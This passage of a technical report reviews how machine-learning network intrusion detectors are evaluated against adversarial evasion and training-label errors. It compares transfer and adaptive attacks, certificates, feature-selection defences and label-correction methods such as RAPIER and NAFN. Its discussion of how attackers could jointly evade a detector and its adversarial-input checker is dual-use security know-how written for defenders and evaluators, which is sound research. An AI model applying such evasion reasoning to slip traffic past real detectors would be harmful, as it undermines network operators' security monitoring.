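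In September 2026, Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, published one of the broadest comparisons so far. The data were 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several public datasets into one format. Alatawi altered attack flows with eight methods, all aimed at a single neural network, and then tried the results on fifteen models and three defences:

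- **Ensembles** of the models that did best on unaltered traffic
- **Adversarially trained models**, which learned to sort flows into normal, attack and "adversarial"
- **An adversarially trained ensemble**, which combines many copies of the best of those models, a boosted-tree model called LightGBM

The table gives the share of altered attacks that the detectors classified as normal. CW∞ is the version of Carlini-Wagner that limits the largest single change.

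| Defence | Average | PGD | FGSM | CW∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | 0.52–0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained models | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last defence reduced average attack success to 0.03, probably from 0.56 rather than the 0.41 given in the abstract. The results section gives 0.56, and the published detection rates imply about the same figure. The 0.03 is an average across eight attack methods, with zero for seven of them and 0.27 for ZOO.

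Plain ensembles did no better on average than the fifteen single models. Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes, and here PGD and FGSM exploited weaknesses that most of the models shared.

The 0.03 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The same eight methods, aimed at the same network, produced both the training and the test samples, so the ensemble may have learned to recognise traces of those methods. Alatawi's results support this explanation. A second model, which classified each altered flow by the method that produced it, was right 97% of the time and almost perfect for four of the eight. An attacker who used another method might leave no such traces. The altered flows were also edited feature vectors, and Alatawi doesn't claim that anyone could send them as traffic.

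### What a transfer test leaves out

Nobody in that comparison attacked the defended model. If s is the altered flow that works best on the surrogate, and f is the defended detector's score, the test measures f(s). An adaptive attacker looks for the lowest score that any permitted flow can get, and

min f(x′) ≤ f(s).

An f(s) above the threshold is therefore weak evidence about the minimum, because the attack may have been aimed at the wrong model. If f(s) is below the threshold, however, the defence has failed.

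The tester could instead run a query search such as Square Attack directly on the finished ensemble, counting only a "normal" verdict as success. If the ensemble is small enough, the exact search that Zaro used would be better.

### False alarms behind a robust score

Alatawi reports no false-positive rates, but they can be calculated for the undefended models from the published balanced accuracies and detection rates. The attack success rates here are also calculated from the published scores. All of these values are approximate because the scores are rounded.

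| Undefended model | False-positive rate | Detection rate, unaltered attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1% | 97% | 71% |
| XGBoost | 1% | 97% | 52% |
| Simple neural network | 1% | 91% | 32% |
| LightGBM | 6% | 98% | 25% |

LightGBM was the most robust of the fifteen, but it raises about six times as many false alarms as the others in the table. Raising its threshold to give 1% false positives would make it miss more altered attacks, and it might then fall behind the neural network. The published scores for the final ensemble are consistent with any false-positive rate up to about 3%, which could mean up to 30,000 false alerts a day on the example network with 1,000,000 daily flows.

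*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes a fairer procedure for comparing defences. It sets every model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, then attacks only the samples that all the models detect when unaltered. If each model were instead tested on whichever samples it detected, a model that missed the difficult samples could look robust because it was tested only on easy ones. The paper also reports each model's detection rate on unaltered malware, which would show whether a defence had made the model worse at detecting it.

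### Detecting altered inputs

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a second model that looks for signs of manipulation. The second model's false alarms add to the detector's, so if each flags 1% of benign flows, together they can flag up to 2%.

The second model also gives the attacker something new to evade. Suppose the main detector raises an alert at 0.80 and the second model at 0.50. An attack designed only against the main detector might score 0.30 on the first and 0.90 on the second, so it gets caught. An adaptive attacker would minimise

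f(x′) + λ·g(x′),

where g is the second model's score and λ sets how much weight it gets. The result might score 0.70 and 0.40, which triggers neither alert. The attacker has given up some margin on the main detector that wasn't needed anyway.

Even without such an attack, the gains from a defence can be modest. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* tested four detectors against attacks designed on four kinds of substitute model. The detectors caught 49% to 64% of the altered traffic on average without a defence, and 60% to 70% with one that uses a Bayesian rule to combine evidence. But against attacks designed on a random forest, the defence lowered a decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39%.

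### Choosing features that attackers can't easily change

An attacker can't fool a detector by changing a feature it doesn't read. elShehaby and Matrawy use their Perturb-ability Score to choose which features to drop. They call a feature "low" if it scores 0, the hardest to change, "high" if it scores at least 0.87, and "medium" if it falls in between. The 0.87 cut-off is about the fifth root of 0.5, the score of a feature with one partial obstacle and no others. UNSW-NB15 has 25 low, 4 medium and 18 high features out of 47. The corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has 38 low, 19 medium and 31 high out of 88.

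Three ways of using the score were tested. The first trains a model on only the low-scoring features. The second keeps the model's structure but replaces the other features with a fixed neutral value, such as their average, during both training and use. The third replaces them only during use, so an operator doesn't have to retrain a running detector.

Removing the features before training barely changed a neural network's F1, which went from 0.956 to 0.954 on UNSW-NB15 and stayed at 1.000 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. elShehaby and Matrawy also tested the defences on recordings of malware traffic, using an attack that adds a little random padding to packets without any knowledge of the model. Before the defence, the padding let up to 39% of the attacks past a support vector machine and 38% past a convolutional network. With the defence, no attacks got past either model. The other two models resisted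 the padding even without the defence. The success rates of the constrained ZOO and Carlini-Wagner attacks also fell to 0%, although that test used only the third version of the defence.

The design almost guarantees these zeros. Padding changes packet sizes, so a model that uses nothing derived from packet sizes gets the same input with or without padding. This is an advantage over adversarial training, because it holds for any amount of padding. But an adaptive attacker would manipulate the remaining features, and the experiments don't include one. In malware traffic, that attacker could start with the server's replies, because the attacker often controls the server.

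The high detection scores on the remaining features also need checking. The protocol is rated zero for how easily an attacker can change it, so the model keeps it, but it is one of the two features that nearly reveal the label in UNSW-NB15. A feature may be hard for an attacker to change because it reflects how the test network was set up. Only a test on another network could show whether the features rated hard to change describe attacks.

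Hiding features only during use can make a detector miss more attacks or raise more false alerts. On the malware recordings, it reduced the support vector machine's detection rate from 99.7% to 30.6%. elShehaby and Matrawy recovered much of the loss by adjusting the model's outputs and threshold. The harm is less visible on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where hiding all but the low features reduced the neural network's F1 from 0.9997 to 0.984. The published precision and accuracy imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.002% to 0.2%, although elShehaby and Matrawy describe the changes in this test as slight. With that increase, the example network would go from about 20 false alerts a day to about 2,100.

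### What a certificate guarantees

The kind of verification that Flood used to find evasions can also prove that a defined set of inputs contains none. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem in terms of a condition on the inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. If no input that meets the condition produces an unsafe output, the certificate states that

for every x in S, the model gives the required verdict,

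where S is the set of inputs that meet the condition. It says nothing about inputs outside S, and it doesn't establish that S contains working attacks or that the required verdict is the right one.

Most certificates are local, meaning that S is a small region around one known flow and the verdict must stay the same throughout it. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues instead wrote global specifications, which describe whole kinds of traffic. Under one such rule, roughly, a flow is benign if it has a normal connection set-up, a normal web request, ordinary timing and enough time since the last flow between the same two machines. They generated extra training flows that fit these rules, trained a small network on them, and used a verifier to check whether the network obeyed the rules. When the verifier found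 a counterexample, they checked whether real traffic could look like that, and tightened the rule if it couldn't. For some rules, they worked through more than 40 counterexamples.

Flood's thesis reports results for denial-of-service attacks. The models trained on CIC-IDS2017, and half of the test flows were benign. The F1 scores were:

| Model | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | New attacks with varied speeds and page sizes |
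|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.558 | 0.562 |
| LUCID | 0.542 | 0.547 |
| Network trained with specifications | 0.911 | 0.952 |

The thesis describes the gain as more than 35% in accuracy, but the table gives F1, which rose by 35 and 39 points. The same approach also helped detect a kind of attack that was not in the training data. A network trained only on denial of service scored 0.887 on remote-login password guessing in the 2018 data, compared with 0.446 for an ordinary network. Both attacks repeat connections rapidly, and the specifications trained the network to detect that pattern.

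The improvement seems to come more from this expert knowledge than from robustness. Flood also trained a network to be locally robust and verified that it was, but the network scored only 0.579 on the other dataset. LUCID received no comparable expert knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that its design is worse.

The defence lowered accuracy on the training data from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96. Flood thinks the original figure reflected overfitting, which is plausible given how badly the ordinary network transferred to other data. Still, the thesis doesn't give the false-positive rate, and if even a small part of that 4% to 12% error consists of false alarms, an operator would struggle with them. Verification also limits the model's size, because checking one specification took 41 seconds for a network with about 44,000 weights but five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million.

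Flood also measured how many flows in the datasets fall within the specifications, a check that few certification papers include. For the malicious classes, the table counts only the specifications that the verifier proved:

| Specification | Training flows covered | Test flows covered |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, malicious | 65.6% | 82.8% |
| Denial of service, benign | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Remote-login guessing, malicious | 40.9% | 57.4% |
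| Remote-login guessing, benign | 10.9% | 0.1% |

The guarantee therefore covers most of the malicious flows in the denial-of-service test but only about 2% of the benign ones, so it can't bound the false-positive rate. Flood explains that the benign figures are low because the rules target only particular kinds of benign traffic.

A proof can also be correct when the rule it checks is wrong. As printed in the thesis, the specification for Hulk floods requires the network to classify them as benign. This is presumably a misprint, but a verifier would check this rule in the same way as the intended one.

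### Certificates from random noise

Larger models usually need a statistical method called randomised smoothing. The detector adds random noise to a flow's features many times, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning verdict has a clear lead, a small change to the original flow can't overturn it. With two classes and the same amount of noise on every feature, the vote is safe within a straight-line distance of

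R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

This certificate covers one flow at a time and applies to the voting detector, not to the original model. It also holds only at a chosen confidence level, because p is estimated from a sample. If 200 noisy copies all agree, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.985, which gives an R of 0.54. The password guesser who changed one character in a command could easily produce flows more than 0.54 away from the original flow.

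*BARS*, a 2023 method for traffic classifiers, adapts the shape of the noise to the model's decision boundary because traffic features differ widely. Flood applied it to the verified denial-of-service network, but the certified regions meant very little. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, yet the noise mostly pushed features below 0, and the certified distances came out well above 1. After Flood clipped the noisy values to the valid range, they no longer changed the verdict. Flood writes that the thesis's own approach outperforms certification, but the comparison covers one unusual network, and Flood acknowledges that BARS works as intended in more general settings. The two methods also serve different purposes, since BARS certifies how far one flow can move without changing the verdict, while Flood's specifications describe a whole class of traffic.

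*CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, aims to guarantee robustness against changes closer to those an attacker makes: padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones. Such a guarantee is easier to interpret than one stated as a distance in rescaled features, but it still doesn't cover a switch to another attack tool.

The software that issues robustness certificates can be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier programs for one family of networks could certify inputs that weren't robust, and that an attacker could exploit this. They wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

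### Lessons from earlier defences

In machine-learning security research, many defences looked strong against existing attacks but failed against attacks designed for them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) summarises the lessons from those failures. A tester should attack the complete defence, including any second model, use several different kinds of attack, confirm that the attacks' changes stay within the stated limits, and report how well the attacks work. Otherwise, a defence can appear strong only because the attacks were weak.

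One common cause of such mistakes is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the evasions. Tree ensembles do this by nature, as ZOO's results against XGBoost showed. A detector that does better as the attacker's budget grows is a warning sign, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Flood reported this in one test and attributed it to clipping the features to their valid range.

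Researchers in other fields also make the mistake of testing defences only with fixed attacks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Some had looked effective in such tests, but simple adjustments to the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

### Do recent papers follow them?

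Several recent papers on intrusion detection don't test their defences against an attacker who knows about them. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026) proposes two detectors of altered traffic and assumes that the attacker is unaware of them. This is a reasonable first test, and the paper states the assumption openly, but it leaves out the attacker who matters most for this kind of defence. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) proposes a defence that disturbs selected features so that attackers can't learn from the detector's responses. Its tests cover transfer attacks, searches along the decision boundary and quiet probing. A harder test would use an attacker who knows about the disturbance and averages it out over repeated queries.

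*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) provides a certificate and also tests its defence with transfer attacks. The share of attacks that failed was always higher than the certified accuracy, as expected if the certificate is valid. The paper rightly calls this a consistency check and not a proof. The check is lenient because the paper describes the attack as PGD on an XGBoost surrogate, and XGBoost has no useful gradient for PGD to follow.

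Other papers test defences more rigorously. elShehaby and Matrawy tested their 2026 defence against gradient-based attacks by giving the attackers full knowledge of the model, and Flood attacked the specification-trained networks directly. These few papers are too small a sample to show how common adaptive testing has become.

One round of adaptive attack may not be enough to test a defence if the defender keeps updating the model. *NetGuise* (2026) disguises traffic to get past classifiers used for censorship. It retrained the classifier on disguised traffic, then retrained the disguise against the new classifier, and the new disguise got past it in new ways. A defence that relies on retraining therefore needs testing over several rounds, with the attacker going last in each.

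## Testing the effect of accidental label errors

Operators retrain detectors to keep up with changes in the network or to counter new evasions. Each time, someone has to label fresh traffic, and some of the labels will be wrong. *FlowRefiner* (Zhan et al., 2025) attributes these mistakes to human error and inaccurate automatic labelling. To measure the harm, researchers usually start with labels they trust, change some of them in the training data, retrain the detector and score it against the correct labels. The result depends on the share of labels changed, called the noise rate, and on which flows get the wrong labels.

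### Three patterns of error

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, describe label noise as a set of probabilities. If Y* is a flow's true class, Y its label in the training data and x its feature vector, then

η_ki(x) = P(Y = i | Y* = k, x)

is the chance that a flow of class k with these features gets the label i. The transition matrix arranges these values with one row for each true class, so every row adds up to 1. The examples in the table are invented:

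| Pattern | What the chance of an error depends on | Example | Benign flows labelled as attacks | Attacks labelled as benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | A faulty script changes labels at random | 20% | 20% |
| Class-dependent | The true class | Analysts overlook attacks of every kind equally often | 0% | 40% |
| Feature-dependent | The flow itself | Analysts overlook one whole port scan | 0% | 100% of the scan, 0% of other attacks |

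### When uniform noise is harmless

Suppose there are two classes, and let p*(x) be the true probability that a flow with features x is an attack. If a share ε of all labels is wrong at random, the share of such flows that carry an attack label is

p(x) = (1 − ε)·p*(x) + ε·(1 − p*(x)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p*(x).

When a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best rule is to flag a flow if p*(x) is above 0.5. As long as ε is below 0.5, p(x) is above 0.5 for exactly the same flows. A model that learned p(x) perfectly would therefore make the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. Oyen and colleagues show that, with c classes, this holds until the noise rate reaches (c − 1)/c. For ten classes the limit is 90%, because the wrong labels are divided among nine alternatives.

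Class-dependent noise can change the classifier's decisions at much lower error rates. If analysts overlook 40% of attacks but never mislabel benign traffic, p(x) is 0.6·p*(x), so most flows with features x are labelled as attacks only if more than 83% of them are attacks.

Even with uniform noise, the result assumes a perfect model and unlimited data. Without these, wrong labels can still cause false alarms. A k-nearest-neighbours model, for example, gives a flow the most common label among the k most similar training flows. Suppose all the neighbours of a benign flow are benign but each has a 20% chance of a wrong label. The model then raises a false alarm 20% of the time with k = 1, 5.8% with k = 5 and 0.04% with k = 25. The ideal decision is the same in all three cases, but a false-positive rate of 5.8% would make the detector useless to most operators.

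Label errors can also make the alert threshold wrong. With 20% uniform noise, p(x) never exceeds 0.8, even for a flow that is certainly an attack, so a perfectly trained detector with a threshold just above 0.80 would never raise an alert. Uniform noise doesn't change the order of the scores, so the operator can fix this by choosing a new threshold, but needs correctly labeled validation flows to do so. Suppose 200 of 10,000 "benign" validation flows are really attacks, and the detector correctly gives them the highest scores. An operator who allows 1% false positives will set the threshold so that 100 of the 10,000 flows exceed it. All 100 are attacks, so the detector misses the other 100 attacks even though it ranks every flow correctly.

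### How 1% noise can spoil half of a class

Suppose a training set contains 990,000 benign flows and 10,000 attack flows, and 1% of all labels are flipped at random:

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 980,100 | 9,900 |
| Attack | 100 | 9,900 |

Half of the flows labelled as attacks are benign, while only about 0.01% of the flows labelled benign are attacks. Half of the attack labels are wrong whenever the noise rate equals the true share of attacks, so a large share of the labels for a rare class can be wrong even when the overall noise rate is low.

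A perfect model would still classify benign flows correctly, because only 1% of the flows in any purely benign group are labelled as attacks. However, builders often balance the classes before training. If they keep all 19,800 flows labelled as attacks and draw an equal number labelled benign, a third of the truly benign flows in the balanced set are mislabelled as attacks. The model with k = 5 would then flag about 21% of benign flows.

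Label errors hurt the detection of rare attack types even without balancing. Suppose 20 flows of one attack closely resemble 2,000 benign flows. The noise mislabels about 20 of those benign flows as attacks, so the model gets about as many false examples of this attack as real ones.

### Clustered errors do more damage

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, compared scattered and clustered label errors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing 20% of the training labels in each case. A neural network still recognised nearly 100% of the test digits when the errors were scattered at random, but about 80% when groups of similar digits all received the same wrong label.

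They found that the network, much like a nearest-neighbours model, tends to predict the most common label among similar training examples. Scattered errors seldom outnumber the correct labels among similar examples, but clustered errors do. When errors are clustered and test examples are spread evenly, the share of test examples the model gets wrong roughly equals the share of training labels that are wrong.

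Oyen and colleagues found something similar with artificial data in up to ten classes. The most harmful errors were far from the boundary between classes, where the correct label should be obvious, and they lowered accuracy noticeably at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Several existing methods for handling label noise also lost accuracy when the errors depended on the features. Oyen and colleagues conclude from their theory that any test in which errors are independent of the features gives optimistic results.

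Labelling traffic by address and time, as the makers of CIC-IDS2017 did, tends to produce clustered errors, because one wrong rule mislabels a whole attack.

### Detectors trained without correction

In *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data*, Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2021) trained three models to distinguish ten types of attack on an internet-connected thermostat. They used 14,000 training records with uniform label noise and 6,000 test records with correct labels. The neural network was about as accurate with 40% noise as with none. The other two, a nearest-neighbours model and a model that picks the class with the closest average, lost accuracy faster as noise increased.

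The neural network's result is less surprising than it sounds because, with ten classes and 40% noise, 60% of each class keeps the right label and each wrong label gets only about 4%. The task was also to name the attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes between attacks and benign traffic.

In *Low-Quality Training Data Only?*, Qing, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test. They used small training sets of encrypted traffic and swapped between 20% and 45% of the labels in each of two classes, benign and malicious. Two of the detectors they tested, ETA and FS-Net, do not try to correct labels. ETA is a random forest that uses 386 features, taken from packet lengths and the messages that set up the encryption. FS-Net is a neural network that reads the sequence of packet lengths. The table gives F1 scores after training on 1,000 flows from each class. The test data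 contained ten benign flows for every malicious one.

| Data | Detector | 20% noise | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with added malware traffic | ETA | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| | FS-Net | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Data hidden in encrypted DNS requests | ETA | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| | FS-Net | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Traffic from a security company | ETA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
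| | FS-Net | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

At 45% noise, FS-Net did no better than a detector that flagged every flow in this test, which would have an F1 of 0.17. ETA did better on two of the three datasets, but its results varied widely between random draws of the training data and wrong labels, with standard deviations from 0.14 to 0.34. The published comparison starts at 20% noise and doesn't give either detector's score with correct labels, so some of the poor scores may come from the small training sets.

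We can't rank the models from these results. The neural network was the most resistant model in the thermostat test but the least resistant in this one. The random forest also had more information about each connection in this test.

Qing and colleagues then tested more realistic errors. They labelled benign flows as malicious if the flows went to a website outside a list of the million most popular, as a cautious administrator might. They also labelled all flows from one type of malware as benign, as if nobody had yet reported that malware. ETA's F1 was on average 30% lower with these errors than with random ones. This is the most direct evidence in this report that tests with random errors understate the harm that label errors do to an intrusion detector.

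### Ways to limit the damage

One approach is to change the loss function. Neural networks usually train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. If the network is 99% sure a flow is benign but the label says "attack", the loss is 4.6. This loss has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can change the weights a lot. A robust loss limits their effect, as with 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. If the builders know the transition matrix, they can also use it to convert the network's predictions into the noisy labels they should expect, and compute the loss from those. Qing and colleagues object that the matrix is usually unknown, and that many robust losses assume every wrong label is equally likely.

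The aim of sample selection is to train only on flows with correct labels. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a high loss often points to a wrong label. In a method called co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks low-loss flows for the other to learn from. When Qing and colleagues added co-teaching to FS-Net, the F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data with 20% noise, but fell from 0.44 to 0.20 on the DNS data and from 0.30 to zero on the company's data. A high loss can also mean that a flow is unusual or hard to classify, which is true of many attacks.

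Zhao, Birke and colleagues use a separate model to select samples by judging whether each new label is likely to be correct. On the thermostat data with 40% noise, this raised accuracy from 92.3% to as much as 98.95%. Their system starts from a small batch of correctly labelled flows, which an operator would have to prepare by hand.

Other methods keep the suspect flows and relabel them by similarity. *When Unknown Threat Meets Label Noise* (2025) picks typical flows from dense groups and gives other flows the label of the typical flow they most resemble. With 50% class-dependent label noise, it reports 89.0% accuracy on known attacks in a dataset of encrypted malware traffic. Zhan et al. group similar flows to find doubtful labels, then correct them when the model is confident. Relabelling works well against scattered errors, but if a whole group of similar flows has the same wrong label,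 comparing them with each other won't reveal the mistake.

Human review can correct such groups. Zhao, Birke and colleagues tested a version of their system that sends uncertain cases to an expert. It raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8% on records of failed computing jobs with 40% noise. The expert was simulated and always right, but Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that real experts struggle to verify network flows.

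Reviewers find the most errors for their time by checking the rare class. In the example with 1,000,000 flows, checking the 19,800 flows labelled as attacks would find 9,900 of the 10,000 errors. But it would miss all 100 attacks labelled as benign, and those errors may matter more.

### RAPIER: correcting small sets of encrypted traffic

RAPIER, a system that Qing and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies on the assumption that benign flows resemble each other and so form a dense region in feature space, while malicious flows, which come from many kinds of malware, are scattered. If so, a flow's position gives some information about its true class even when its label is wrong.

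RAPIER works in five steps:

1. An autoencoder turns the lengths of a flow's first 50 packets into 32 numbers. It doesn't use the labels, so wrong ones can't affect it.
2. A second model learns which combinations of these numbers are common among flows labelled benign. RAPIER takes the half of the training set that looks most typical, keeps the half of those flows that are closest to each other, and labels them benign.
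3. It takes an equal number of flows that are farthest from this benign core and labels them malicious.
4. Seven ordinary classifiers learn from these two groups and vote on the remaining flows.
5. Generative networks add artificial flows, some of them where new malware might appear, and the final detector trains on everything with co-teaching.

With 500 flows from each class and 45% label noise, RAPIER had an F1 of 0.776 on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data and 0.770 on the DNS data. It scored 0.855 on a third test, which added the DNS attacks to the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 test data but not to the training data. Its scores changed by only about 0.02 to 0.05 between 20% and 45% noise. Its scores with the realistic errors were within 0.03 of those with random errors.

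The paper reports average improvements of 215% to 353% over eight other methods at 45% noise. These percentages are hard to interpret because some of those methods did no better than flagging every flow, and dividing by a very low score produces a huge percentage. Comparing RAPIER with ETA without any correction is more useful. With 1,000 flows from each class of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, ETA scored higher at 20% noise (0.83 against 0.77), the two tied at 25%, and RAPIER scored much higher at 45% (0.78 against 0.40).

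RAPIER probably loses at low noise rates because it introduces errors of its own. On the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, about 16% of the labels were wrong after correction, almost regardless of how many had been wrong before. That is much better than 45% but only slightly better than 20%, and correction would probably make a training set with 5% noise worse. About 8.5% of the labels were wrong after correction on the DNS data, and less than 4.3% on the company's data.

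Label correction doesn't fully undo the damage either. With 1,000 flows from each class of the DNS data, RAPIER scored 0.95 when all labels were correct. With 30% label noise, it scored 0.64 or 0.78; the paper gives both figures for this setting.

Qing and colleagues also obtained about 2.9 million benign and 790,000 malicious flows from a security company. The flows were recorded between 2017 and 2021, and experts had checked their labels. They trained on flows from 2017 and tested on later ones, which is a fairly demanding split. RAPIER's best F1 with 500 flows from each class was 0.77.

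An operator would still receive too many false alarms. As Qing and colleagues reduced malicious flows in the DNS test from one per 10 benign flows to one per 50, F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The published precision and F1 imply a false-positive rate of about 3% to 4%. On the example network with 1,000,000 flows a day, that rate would produce more than 30,000 false alerts a day.

The assumption behind RAPIER won't suit every kind of attack, since the nearly identical flows of a flood could easily form the densest region in the data. RAPIER also depends on its own features. When Qing and colleagues replaced them with the flow features from CICFlowMeter, it detected no malicious flows. Its results therefore shouldn't be applied to the flow-based detectors in most of the other studies.

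### NAFN: learning a new attack from ten examples

Wrong labels do the most harm when there are few labels. In *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that can already recognise benign traffic and several common attacks and must learn three new attacks from ten labelled flows each. A 10% noise rate therefore means one wrong label per new attack.

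They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and two datasets of device traffic, Edge-IIoT from an industrial setting and IoT-NID from a smart home. They treated the three rarest attacks in each dataset as new and gave 10% to 50% of these attacks' flows the label of another new attack. They didn't switch any labels between attack and benign.

Their method, NAFN, first converts each flow's opening 20 packets into 320 numbers, written here as a vector e. It averages the ten vectors for each new attack c to get a prototype p_c, then repeatedly recalculates the prototype from the half of the flows most similar to it. Each flow then gets the score

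s(e) = sim(e, p_c) − max over c′ ≠ c of sim(e, p_c′),

where sim measures similarity. A low score means that the flow resembles another attack about as much as the one on its label, or more. NAFN discards the five lowest-scoring flows and replaces them with five artificial vectors, based on the flows it kept and on statistics from the attacks and benign traffic it already knows.

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the average F1 for the new attacks was 93.4% with correct labels. With 50% label noise, it fell to 35.3% without correction and to 87.0% with NAFN. The recovery was weaker on the other datasets. On Edge-IIoT, NAFN roughly doubled the uncorrected score to 65.9%, compared with 82.2% with correct labels. On IoT-NID, it reached 60.5%, compared with 86.1% with correct labels. These results are for a classifier that compares each flow with the nearest labelled examples. Without correction, performance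 generally fell fastest once the noise rate passed 30%.

With three new attacks and uniform noise, correct flows are still the largest group at a noise rate of 50%. Of the ten flows labelled as a given attack, five are correct and the other five are divided between the two other attacks. Under these conditions, the formula from Oyen and colleagues implies that the labels remain usable up to 67% noise. If all five wrong flows came from the same attack, they would equal the correct ones in number, and the prototype might represent the wrong attack. Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues list such uneven noise as future work.

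Correction can make detection worse when the labels are already right. Discarding half of the correctly labelled flows lowered the F1 for the new attacks by up to about 20 percentage points, although the average over all classes usually fell by only 1 to 5 points. NAFN did best under heavy noise when the share it discarded was close to the true noise rate, but an operator wouldn't know that rate. Someone would also have to notice the noise before using NAFN.

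Replacing the discarded flows can be essential. With logistic regression, which classifies flows by weighted sums of the 320 numbers, discarding flows without replacing them gave an F1 of only 32.7% for the new attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, compared with 82.7% when artificial flows replaced them. The nearest-example classifier scored 87.0% either way. General-purpose outlier detectors worked less well than the prototype method, and often left the new attacks with a lower F1 than no correction.

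### A rare test across networks

Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues reviewed six earlier intrusion detectors designed for noisy labels and found that none had been tested across networks. They therefore trained NAFN on one dataset and taught it the three new attacks from another. They measured how well it separated those attacks from benign traffic at false-positive rates up to 1%. The table converts their scores into the average detection rate over that range, again for the nearest-example classifier:

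| First network | Source of the new attacks | Correct labels | 50% noise | 50% noise with NAFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Edge-IIoT | 95% | 65% | 91% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | IoT-NID | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| Edge-IIoT | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Edge-IIoT | IoT-NID | 88% | 80% | 84% |
| IoT-NID | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 92% | 68% | 93% |
| IoT-NID | Edge-IIoT | 88% | 53% | 80% |

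NAFN helped in every combination. But when the detector moved from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to IoT-NID, it caught few attacks even with correct labels, so the change of network did far more harm than the label errors. In most of the other combinations, label errors lowered detection noticeably, even though they only involved labeling one attack as another.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each of the 100 tests that Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues averaged contained 40 flows per class. One false alarm among 40 benign flows gives a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so no single test could directly measure performance at a rate of 1%.

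### What the usual tests leave out

Most of these experiments scatter the errors at random, and the realistic test by Qing and colleagues is the main exception. Their training sets, and those for NAFN, also contain equal numbers of flows from each class. This avoids the problem in the example with 1,000,000 flows, where flipping only 1% of the labels makes half of the attack class wrong. In a balanced set, flipping 20% of the labels makes 20% of that class wrong.

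The test labels may also be wrong. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) examined 62 recordings labelled as traffic from the attack tool Cobalt Strike. In 20 of them, no encrypted flow went to any address known to belong to the attackers. The paper also found 1,960 flows, 11.2% of the data, that were labelled benign although they went to addresses close to a known control server. Some of these labels may be right, since unrelated customers of a hosting company often have neighbouring addresses. The paper warns that label noise may be as large as the differences between the detectors it compares, whose average F1 scores range from 0.76 to 0.86.

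Wrong test labels can make a detector look worse than it is. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) labels the traffic in CIC-IDS2017 by day, so ordinary traffic on a day with an attack counts as an attack. Even a perfect detector would appear to miss many attacks under these labels, because it would not flag the ordinary traffic. Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is, as the unlabelled port scan in CIC-IDS2017 probably did.

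An average score can also hide the loss of useful labels during correction. One method described by Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues sorts flows with a decision tree and flags any label in the minority at the end of a branch as suspect. If a few real attacks end up in a branch full of similar benign flows, the method will flag their labels, which are the ones most needed to train the detector. Only separate scores for the rare attacks would reveal this.

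### A fairer test

Existing studies already contain most of the parts of a good test, although none of them combines all of these:

| Part of the test | Published practice |
|---|---|
| Reference labels | Zaro started from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and removed flows with contradictory labels |
| Split | Qing and colleagues trained on the first day of each public dataset and tested on later traffic |
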